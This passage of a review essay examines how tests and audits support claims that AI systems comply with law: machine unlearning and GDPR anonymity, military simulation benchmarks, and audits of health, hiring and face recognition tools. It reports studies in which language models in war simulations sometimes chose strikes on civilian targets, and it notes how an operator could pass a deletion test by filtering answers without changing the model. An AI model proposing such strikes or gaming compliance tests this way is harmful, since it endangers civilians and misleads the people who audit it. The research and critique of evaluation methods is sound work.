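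*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) builds on a standard called certified unlearning. This standard uses almost the same formula as differential privacy, but compares the adjusted model with one retrained from scratch without the deleted records. When ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell the two models apart. Larger values of ε permit more of the deleted data's influence to remain.

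Auditors cannot observe ε directly, so they must run statistical tests. Suppose an operator's unlearning meets the standard only at an ε of 1, with a δ of zero, and an auditor uses a test that wrongly flags 5% of properly retrained models. The formula allows that test to flag the operator's model at most 2.7 times as often, or 13.6% of the time, so the model would pass at least 86% of the time while still carrying traces of the deleted data. If the auditor could run ten independent tests and treat any failure as a violation, the chance of catching the operator would rise to as much as 77%, but 40% of operators who had fully retrained their models would also fail.

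A model can also pass a deletion test because of how the operator defines the deletion. If someone asks a company to erase a medical record and a second copy remains in the training data, a model retrained without the erased record will still learn from the copy. The adjusted model may match the retrained one perfectly and still reveal the person's illness. If a test checks only the model's answers, an operator could also pass it by filtering out answers about the person and leaving the model unchanged.

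Operators have a reason to unlearn as little as they can, because unlearning can make a model less accurate. In the theory that Lin and colleagues use, the limit on accuracy loss is proportional to the square of the share of data deleted, divided by ε. Doubling the deletions therefore quadruples the limit, and a laxer ε lowers it. The theory assumes a model with a single best solution, which large neural networks generally lack, so the exact relationship may not hold for them. To claim compliance with the right to erasure, a paper would have to show not only that the model passed an unlearning test, but also that the operator found every copy of the data and that the data's remaining influence on the model does not identify anyone.

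### The regulators' case-by-case view

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has not endorsed any of these measurements as proof of anonymity. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by Ireland's regulator, says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant". Regulators should apply the GDPR's usual test of reasonably likely means to each case and review the developer's documentation. The board lists resistance to state-of-the-art attacks as one kind of evidence, but says the list is neither compulsory nor complete.

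If a company trained a model unlawfully but then shows that using the model involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR would not apply to that use and that the unlawful training should not affect it. An unsupported claim of anonymity could therefore deprive people of protection they should have.

The opinion does not specify which attacks to run, how much access to give the attacker or what success rate is too high. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) partly fill this gap by matching a type of attack to each of three risks that European regulators had earlier named: singling a person out, linking records about the same person, and inferring something new about them. They use membership inference as a proxy for linking. They concede that these attacks cover only some forms of each risk and that no single success rate marks the legal limit.

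Membership inference is thus a proxy too. The legal question is whether someone can identify a person, but the attacker in these experiments usually starts with that person's full record. An AUC of 0.8 is a good reason to doubt a claim of anonymity, but it does not settle the legal question.

Whether data is anonymous also depends on who holds it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July, follow the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data set can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A paper's claim that its data is "anonymous" is therefore incomplete unless it says in whose hands. Likewise, an attack experiment is relevant to a given recipient only if that recipient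 could plausibly obtain the access the experiment assumes.

### Synthetic data as practical risk reduction

Some researchers consider the attacks too pessimistic. Ganev and De Cristofaro quote the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which says synthetic data make re-identification "virtually impossible". They also cite Giomi and colleagues, who found the risks generally very low, but argue that this work underestimates leaks because its measures rely on distances between records. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the results for the 800 less exposed people support the view that many individuals face little risk, but those for the other 200 contradict any claim that everyone does.

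A more practical defence is that synthetic data can be useful without being perfectly private. Engineers who test hospital software on artificial records have less reason to open real ones, and a full attack study may be impractical for every small project. Zhao and colleagues accept this. Their proposed Minimum Privacy Claim Standard requires evidence only from papers that use synthetic data to support a privacy claim, not from those that present synthetic data only as a way to reduce risk. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) is more sceptical about the benefits and finds that many existing or planned uses are poorly suited to the problem they are meant to solve.

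The same records may therefore need different evidence in different settings. A hospital can give synthetic records to a contractor under access controls and continue to treat them as personal data, without claiming that they are anonymous. If it later posts the same file online as "anonymous under the GDPR", it makes a full compliance claim, and passing a distance test is not enough to support that claim.

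## Simulation tests of lawful conduct in military systems

Researchers cannot fire on a village to test whether a weapon spares civilians, and even harmless field trials are expensive. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists cost among the main obstacles to ethical testing of autonomous systems such as rescue drones. Unbiased experts are also hard to find, so its method uses a language model to decide which of two simulated outcomes better fits the values that people have described to it. Most of the military studies below also rely on simulations or written scenarios.

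The law at issue is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war. Besides distinction, its relevant rules are proportionality and precaution. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least reduce that harm.

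### How REBAR scores a drone

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, describe a framework for testing autonomous systems in simulation, developed with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. They present it as a way to translate ethical and legal principles into "measurable, repeatable scores". It starts from five principles that an advisory board recommended to the US Department of Defense in 2019:

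- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgement and remain responsible for the system.
- **Equitable:** organisations take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand how the system works, and others can audit how it was made.
- **Reliable:** the system has well-defined uses and undergoes testing for them.
- **Governable:** the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off.

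Diller and colleagues break these principles down into 43 key attributes, such as object detection, then into 121 behaviours and finally into 135 observables. An observable is something a simulator can record, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle.

A simulated flight can record whether a drone detected a truck, but not whether its makers took deliberate steps against bias. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot show how reliable a physical kill switch is, although that is central to the fifth principle. None of the five principles is a rule of IHL, so a high score on all of them would not show that an attack was lawful.

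Each observable has an "ethical difficulty" of up to 100, which depends on the test conditions. In the vehicle detection example, these are time of day, rain, fog and altitude. The difficulty is 10 for a flight at 500 metres at midday in clear weather, and 100 for a flight at 6,000 metres, eight hours from midday, in the heaviest rain and fog. The example measures how hard it is to see. A clear midday view of a wounded fighter who may be trying to surrender would therefore count as easy, though users can write tables with other factors.

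A flight's difficulty is the lowest of the ratings for its conditions. This stops a developer from claiming credit for thick fog on an otherwise easy flight. But a flight in the thickest fog has a difficulty of only 10 if there is no rain, so a failure at "low difficulty" may have happened in hard conditions.

The drone either passes or fails each observable. To pass the vehicle test, it must detect the vehicle in at least half of the frames in which the vehicle is in view. The score for a pass is the observable's difficulty, plus or minus a few points of partial credit, and a fail gets no score. An attribute's score is the lowest among the observables that the drone *passed*, and its "confidence" is the share of observables passed.

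### How a failure can raise the score

Diller and colleagues illustrate the rules with one attribute and two runs. The first two observables feed into one behaviour and the third into another.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1 (difficulty 30) | Passed | Failed |
| Observable 2 (difficulty 80) | Passed | Passed |
| Observable 3 (difficulty 50) | Passed | Passed |
| Attribute's score | 30 | 50 |
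| Attribute's confidence | 100% | 66% |

In the second run, the drone fails the easiest test and its score rises from 30 to 50, because the calculation leaves out the failed test. Its average over both runs is 40, with a confidence of 83.3%, whereas a drone that passed every test in both runs would have averaged 30.

Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately. Two separate numbers are better than a single blended score because readers can see that something went wrong in the second run, but they do not solve the problem.

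Suppose a buyer requires a score of at least 40 and confidence of at least 60%. The buyer would accept a drone that fails the first observable every time, because it scores 50 with 67% confidence, but would reject a drone that never fails, because it scores 30 with 100% confidence.

Confidence also gives every observable the same weight. If each of the 135 observables counted once, a drone that passed 134 and always failed one would have an overall confidence of 99.3%, even if the one it failed concerned civilians. High overall accuracy can hide failures in rare cases in the same way.

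The general formula for confidence would make matters worse because it counts the behaviours directly below an attribute. Both behaviours still have a score in the second run, so the formula gives a confidence of 100%. The worked example instead counts the three observables and gets 66%, which is more informative.

Keeping the attribute's difficulty at 30 in both runs would fix the score, because only the pass rate would then change. This would be consistent with how Diller and colleagues define difficulty, as a property of the test conditions, independent of the drone. Reporting a pass rate for each observable would also show which test the drone had failed.

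### A drone that sees bystanders and ignores them

Diller and colleagues tested the framework on one agent, a simulated four-rotor drone that searches an area for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. They varied the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, how many civilians were nearby, and how close those civilians were. They report 215 configurations at 12 levels of difficulty, but the values they list allow only 72 combinations, and they do not explain the difference.

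The drone was good at classifying enemies and civilian bystanders, and it usually completed its mission. But confidence was low on the attribute that required it not to mark targets near bystanders, even at low difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone could recognise bystanders but failed in how it used that information, so a test of image recognition alone would have made it look safe. The framework can also replace the drone's camera-based detections with perfect ones, which helps engineers tell a vision problem from a reasoning problem.

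The bystander attribute is still a proxy for the legal rules. Marking a target is different from attacking it, and IHL forbids only some attacks near civilians. A drone that never marked a target near a bystander would be more cautious than the law requires, and a commander might still misuse the marks it made.

The designers put civilians into the scenes, so protected people were not rare in the test. But 215 variations on one mission are weaker evidence about other missions than 215 unrelated situations would be. Diller and colleagues do not say what images the drone's detector was trained on. If the images came from the same simulator, its good classification results might not carry over to real footage. The bad result is more convincing than the good ones, because a drone that fails to account for bystanders in a simulation is unlikely to account for them in a real town.

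### Athena AI and the evidence of a careful design

Athena AI is an Australian system that alerts its operator to people and objects that soldiers must not attack. Its classifier identifies non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of injury or surrender. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) write that the tool "enhances compliance with IHL". The group includes people from the company behind the system and from the government-funded research centre that worked on the design.

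They support this with an account of how the team built it. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions, and outside experts reviewed them. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers then worked out how software might help soldiers apply the law, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework that the team reviews every six months. The team keeps a table of ethical risks that names the person responsible for handling each one.

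This is good evidence for a claim about the tool's design, but "enhances compliance" is a claim about what happens when soldiers use it. Roberson and colleagues say the team made "improved ethical decision making" a core performance indicator and can trace each neural network to its results on footage not used to train it. They report neither those results nor the outcome of a legal review under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. They describe further testing, including an independent evaluation by Australian defence scientists, as part of the next stage.

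One way to test the claim would be to show officers the same scenes with and without the tool and count how often they choose to attack a protected person. The developers would also need to report how many surrendering or wounded people the classifier missed. Surrender is rare, so it would be hard to collect the 299 or more scenes needed to show a miss rate below 1%.

Such a test would also show what operators do when the tool gives no alert. The tool identifies people whom soldiers may not attack, so an operator could take the lack of an alert as permission to attack, despite the presumption of civilian status. If the classifier missed one surrendering soldier in ten, an operator who relied on it might be less careful than one without it.

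### Proportionality as a number

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) examines how software can combine several ethical measures into one score. A commander's computer might simulate thousands of possible actions, too many for a person to judge one by one, so the software has to combine the measures without human input. The paper assumes that good measures have already been found and covers only how to weight them.

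Their example is an autonomous weapon facing enemy armoured vehicles, with no known civilians in the area. They assume that its classifier has 85% precision and 75% recall for targets, and 95% precision and 92% recall for non-targets. These figures cannot all come from one test in which the classifier labels every object as either a target or a non-target. With the stated recalls, 85% precision for targets requires about 1.7 non-targets per target, while 95% precision for non-targets requires about 5.2. The figures are assumptions rather than test results, and they do not affect the later calculations.

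The team drew 1,200 values from a probability distribution to represent two measures, "force protection" and "proportionality", in two scenarios. They did not run a battle simulation either. Force protection averaged 15 in the first scenario and 8 in the second, while proportionality averaged 4 in the first and 10 in the second. The team then weighted the measures using three methods and ranked the scenarios by how suitable each was for the weapon.

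| Source of the weights | Weight of force protection | Weight of proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 54% | 46% | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from an expert's estimates | 7% | 93% | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Entropy compared with the other measure | 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The first and third methods rank the first scenario higher, and the second method reverses the order. The ranking also changes when the weight given to force protection crosses 46%, so small decisions about method can determine which scenario looks more suitable for the weapon. Akay and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to include human judgement.

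Akay and colleagues argue that a measure should count for less if it varies by a similar amount in both scenarios. But they weight each measure by its entropy, which is highest when the variation is evenly divided between the two, so the measures they want to play down get more weight. If they had used one minus the entropy, force protection would have had a weight of about 38%, and the second scenario would have ranked first.

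Akay and colleagues say that casualties should have less weight if they are high in every simulated scenario, because they then do not help to tell the scenarios apart. That makes sense for ranking options, but international humanitarian law might forbid all of them. Proportionality is a limit on attacks, and a commander cannot make up for excessive civilian harm by protecting more troops. In a weighted sum, however, a high enough score for force protection can offset a low score for proportionality.

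Akay and colleagues partly address this by leaving the final choice to a human commander, who also approves the measures in advance. But they also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use the method to decide whether to fire. For that use, the weighted sum would need a separate rule that excludes disproportionate attacks before any ranking.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation that scores proportionality as a balance between military advantage and the risk of collateral damage. In the model, military advantage depends partly on authority and falls below zero under high uncertainty. In law, however, the advantage comes from what the attack is expected to achieve. Destroying a radar station offers the same advantage whether a person or a machine has the authority to order it.

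### Language models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models would choose in a fictional war. The war begins when Oceana launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour, Eastland. Six countries then respond over 14 days, with the same model making decisions for all of them. Each day, each country can take up to three of 30 possible actions, ranging from peace talks to air strikes.

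Half of the options on the menu are strikes. Five are on military targets such as an airbase, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets, such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran the simulated war 30 times with each of three models, all since superseded. Each model had ten runs set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

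| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 95% interval | 2.03 to 4.91 | 0.41 to 2.59 | 0.11 to 1.69 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The six countries can take up to 252 actions in a simulation, and a program that chose all 252 at random would order more than 40 civilian strikes. The models mostly avoided such strikes, but not reliably, and the strikes became more common as the war went on. An average of 2.5% of simulations had a civilian strike on each of the first four days, compared with 25.3% on each of the last five. A test with only one question per model would have missed this change. The region made little difference to the number of civilian strikes.

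For civilian targets, the measure is fairly close to the rule of distinction. The menu described the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm" and gave no sign that anyone was using the camp for military purposes. The measure works less well for dual-use targets because, as Drinkall explains, IHL has no such category. The simulation does not contain enough information to decide whether each target was a military objective, so if a model makes 17 dual-use strikes, anywhere from none to all of them could be lawful.

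Drinkall also gives each dual-use or civilian strike a fixed number of expected civilian deaths, based on three of the deadliest recorded attacks on that type of target between 2015 and 2024. A strike on a hospital is assigned 210 deaths, the average of 471, 100 and 60. Some values differ between the main text and the appendix. For example, a refugee camp has 86 in one and 64 in the other. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 early in the war to 27.7 late in the war. These numbers cover only the harm side of proportionality, because the simulation doesn't measure the military advantage of a strike. Drinkall recommends using them only to compare models.

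The set-up may have influenced the results. The models received instructions to act as if real lives were at stake, but these did not mention the law or any rules of engagement, which a real command would supply. Drinkall acknowledges that making half of the available options strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The sample is also small, at thirty runs per model, so Gemini's rate of one run in six has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 34%.

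In the abstract, Drinkall writes that all three models "violated the IHL principle of distinction". Drinkall is more careful in the study itself, explaining that only people can break IHL. The results show that these models, with these instructions, sometimes proposed attacks that a commander could not lawfully approve.

### Checklists written by lawyers

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives models more facts to work with. It contains 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists. The proportionality checklist compares the expected advantage with the expected harm, using past cases as a guide. Three language models used the checklists to grade the answers of nine models, and their majority vote decided whether each answer was lawful.

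Compliance ranged from 31% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force made up 38% of violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%. Five models could reason at length before answering, and doing so raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

All three judges were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios and found that the checklists made the judges considerably more accurate. They report overall accuracy and the share of lawful answers wrongly marked as violations, but not the share of violations missed. Readers can calculate that share because the reported percentages fit only if 13 of the answers were lawful and 14 were not. Of the 14 violations, Claude missed two, GPT-5.4 Pro missed one and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed three. Missed violations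 count as compliance, so they make the models look more lawful than they are, although the majority vote should catch some of them.

Li and colleagues took more care than most to keep the test scenarios separate from the training data. Language models may have been trained on accounts of these wars, so the team gave them the start of each scenario and discarded any that a model could continue from memorised text. They also used a statistical test for memorisation, but only on open models, because it needs internal data that companies do not release for closed ones.

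The benchmark also shows that a model's compliance score may not hold for a compressed version of it. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to run on less memory, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. A score for the full model would therefore be misleading if an army installed the compressed version on a drone.

*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models with questions drawn from US military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and ethics, and found systematic failures. Such questions are a reasonable minimum test, since a model that answers them incorrectly is unlikely to apply the rules correctly. But a model can correctly answer that hospitals are protected and still fail to recognise one from a confused report.

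### What a score can tell a commander

In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025), an engineer and a lawyer, doubt that any of these methods could establish compliance. They argue that simulations cannot fully reproduce a battlefield and that no data set covers every combination of terrain, population and passing civilians. They also think it may be technically impossible to build safeguards for proportionality into a system. The duty to weigh expected harm against expected advantage stays with the commander, whatever technology is involved.

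A strike on Drinkall's bridge has a value of five civilian deaths whether an enemy column is about to cross or has already gone, but those deaths might be excessive only if the column has gone.

Commanders already use numerical thresholds. Drinkall cites research on US practice in Iraq in 2003, when a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president. The threshold determined who had to make the decision, not whether the attack was lawful. Similarly, a poor benchmark score could lead to closer review or keep a system out of certain missions. Diller and colleagues used their bystander result this way.

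The best argument for such benchmarks is that they let engineers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, compare systems under the same conditions and find some failures before a system reaches the field. Assaad and Dorsey want more testing throughout a system's life and criticize developers who skip it. But as with attacks on privacy claims, passing a test is weaker evidence that a system complies than failing is that it doesn't.

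Even good tests will miss some failures. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) imagines a drone that its developers tested against the usual clothing of the region. It still kills several civilians because it misreads one traditional pattern from a particular angle, which the developers did not know to test for. Several platoons have the same accident in the same month. Kwik proposes that armed forces report and analyse such failures while a system is in use, so that other units can change how they use it before the accident happens again.

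## Evidence from systems in use

Once people use a system, its records can show what happened to real patients or job applicants, including problems its developers didn't think to test for. How much anyone learns depends on who can see the records. In the five cases below, access ranges from a hospital's full patient data, available to a research team, to a few slides leaked to journalists.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

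Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. News reports identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

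The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm performed well on the industry's usual test, which is how accurately a product predicts cost. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading products, including this one, on that measure. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a similar check on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and also checked how the algorithm's scores related to the patients' health.

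| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Actual cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm used cost as a proxy for health needs, and its scores matched costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because of barriers to getting care, so accurate cost predictions understated their needs.

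Because medical records can miss illnesses, Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm had influenced who entered the programme, so they had to check that the programme had not changed these measurements much.

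The study gives two estimates of how far a correction would change who gets help. The better-known one comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above that cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health that year, which no algorithm could know in advance.

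The other estimate is closer to what a developer could achieve. The team trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted cost and 26.7% under one that predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the first.

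Optum told reporters that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise. Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's records to test how much doctors had corrected the scores, and found that doctors there had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

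The company also repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide and found the same problem. This replication is important because the original study covered only insured patients at a single hospital. Working with the researchers, the company tried a label that combined cost with health, which cut the measured bias by 84%.

Predicting cost had some justification, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Predicting illness is also imperfect, because the hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most from extra appointments, and those may not be the sickest. Identifying them would take an experiment that compares similar patients with and without the programme.

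*An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson et al., 2021) later found the same kind of problem in a different type of label, the standard severity grade for knee X-rays. Black patients report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The standard grade explained only 9% of this racial gap in pain, while a model trained to predict patients' own pain reports from the same X-rays explained 43%.

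### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to make this sort of evidence public through *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023. Employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have the tools checked each year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit is a short calculation. The auditor works out an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. This is the same ratio of selection rates that the four-fifths rule uses. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a biased tool.

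Few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of those employers had open jobs covered by the law at the time, and the students found 14 audits among them, or 5%. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest collection so far, with 116 audits from 31 organisations found by November 2024 after more than a year of searching. Some of those organisations sold the tools.

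Employers that published no audit were not necessarily breaking New York City's Local Law 144. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer may also have done an audit and kept it private. As *Null Compliance* points out, fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published audit with bad results could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

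The students found that nearly all the audits they collected reported ratios above 0.8, but the published ratios are a poor sample because employers with worse results had good reason not to publish. Gerchick and colleagues later reported that 53% of their 116 audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit may contain dozens of ratios, so most ratios can be above 0.8 even if half of the audits include one below it.

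### Why a published ratio does not show lawful hiring

A published ratio may not describe the employer that posted it. The law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, so an audit can include little or no data from that employer. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data, as they did in 16% of the audit reports. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, which produces similar results for every group whatever the tool does.

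The median can also be the wrong cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an automated test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and all of them are men, the published audit will not show this.

Missing information is another problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so that the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If those 100 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 90 out of 300, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

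Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that included the number of missing applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure was 28%.

Even a complete and accurate ratio would not cover age or disability, or show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) observed that audits of hiring tools concentrate on the 80% threshold and rarely mention any check that the tool works. Yet some companies made broad claims based on these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the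 number of applicants in each group.

In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute based on interviews with auditors and other experts, Groves (2024) judges that the law failed to make hiring fairer but had the benefit of creating a standard test. Auditors also said that the law had prompted some companies to adopt wider checks on their use of AI.

### The state comptroller's audit

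The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

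The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff later reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these, so they remain potential violations.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations proactively or to fully investigate those the comptroller had identified. This account comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consultancy that sells the bias audits the law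 requires and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November client alert, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

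### Facial recognition in South Wales

A public body in New York had to judge whether companies had tested their tools properly. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales had to decide a similar question about a police force's testing of its own tool in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

From 2017, South Wales Police used cameras in public places to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, argued among other things that the force had breached the public sector equality duty. This duty requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. It concerns the steps an authority takes, so a force can breach it even if nobody shows that its software is biased.

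A lower court had rejected the claim in 2019, partly because there was no firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the force had to look for such evidence itself. The force had "never sought to satisfy themselves, either directly or by way of independent verification", that the software did not have an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex.

The force offered three main answers, and the judges took each in turn.

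A police officer had reviewed the system's alerts and seen no sign of bias. Of 188 alerts for men, 124 were false, and of 102 alerts for women, 84 were false. The judges pointed out that these figures covered only people who had triggered an alert. The system deleted everyone else's data almost at once, so nobody knew how many men and women it had scanned, and the officer's figures could not show which group had the higher rate of false alerts. If the cameras had scanned 40,000 of each, the rate would have been 0.21% for women and 0.31% for men. If they had scanned 60,000 men and 20,000 women, the women's rate would have been about twice the men's.

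The force also relied on the manufacturer, NEC. A witness from the company said it had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups, but that the details were commercially confidential. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said he could not assess the software for bias without those details. The judges found the company's secrecy understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force from meeting its own duty.

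An officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it, but the judges did not consider this enough, because people also make mistakes when identifying faces.

The court did not find that the software was biased, and it did not specify a test or an acceptable error rate. It said it hoped that any force using this new and controversial technology would want to do everything reasonable to make sure the software had no racial or gender bias. A lack of evidence of bias therefore does little to support a compliance claim if nobody has collected the data that could reveal it.

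Good test results would not have been enough to win the case. The court also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that its policies breached the right to privacy by leaving individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to use the cameras. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar gap between accuracy and legality at Clearview AI, a US face recognition company. Clearview said that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" when tested by a civil liberties group's method, but accuracy does not resolve the legal challenges over how the company collected people's photographs.

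South Wales Police did not appeal, and its chief constable said the force could work with the ruling. The force and London's Metropolitan Police later commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference between groups at a match threshold of 0.6. At that setting, with 10,000 people on the watch list, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At lower thresholds, it wrongly flagged Black people significantly more often than others. A force can therefore rely on the finding of no significant difference only if it keeps the threshold at 0.6 or above, and even then there are so few false alerts that a difference between groups is hard to detect.

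Public benchmarks would not have helped the force when it began its trial. Raji and colleagues note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the best-known tests of face recognition, did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019. The institute then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

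### What authorisation of a medical device certifies

Makers of medical AI can cite a regulator's decision, which seems to support a compliance claim much more strongly than a paper's own test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 authorised AI devices by mid-2025, most of which analyse medical images.

Nearly all the AI medical devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The evidence is often laboratory tests or a study of stored images, and seldom a trial on patients. Clearance covers only the device's stated use. It doesn't certify that patients do better when doctors use the device, or that a hospital using it complies with discrimination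 or privacy law.

FDA regulations state that clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and that a company that suggests otherwise is misbranding its product. Even one of the most useful surveys of cleared devices, by Windecker and colleagues, describes them as approved in its title, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025).

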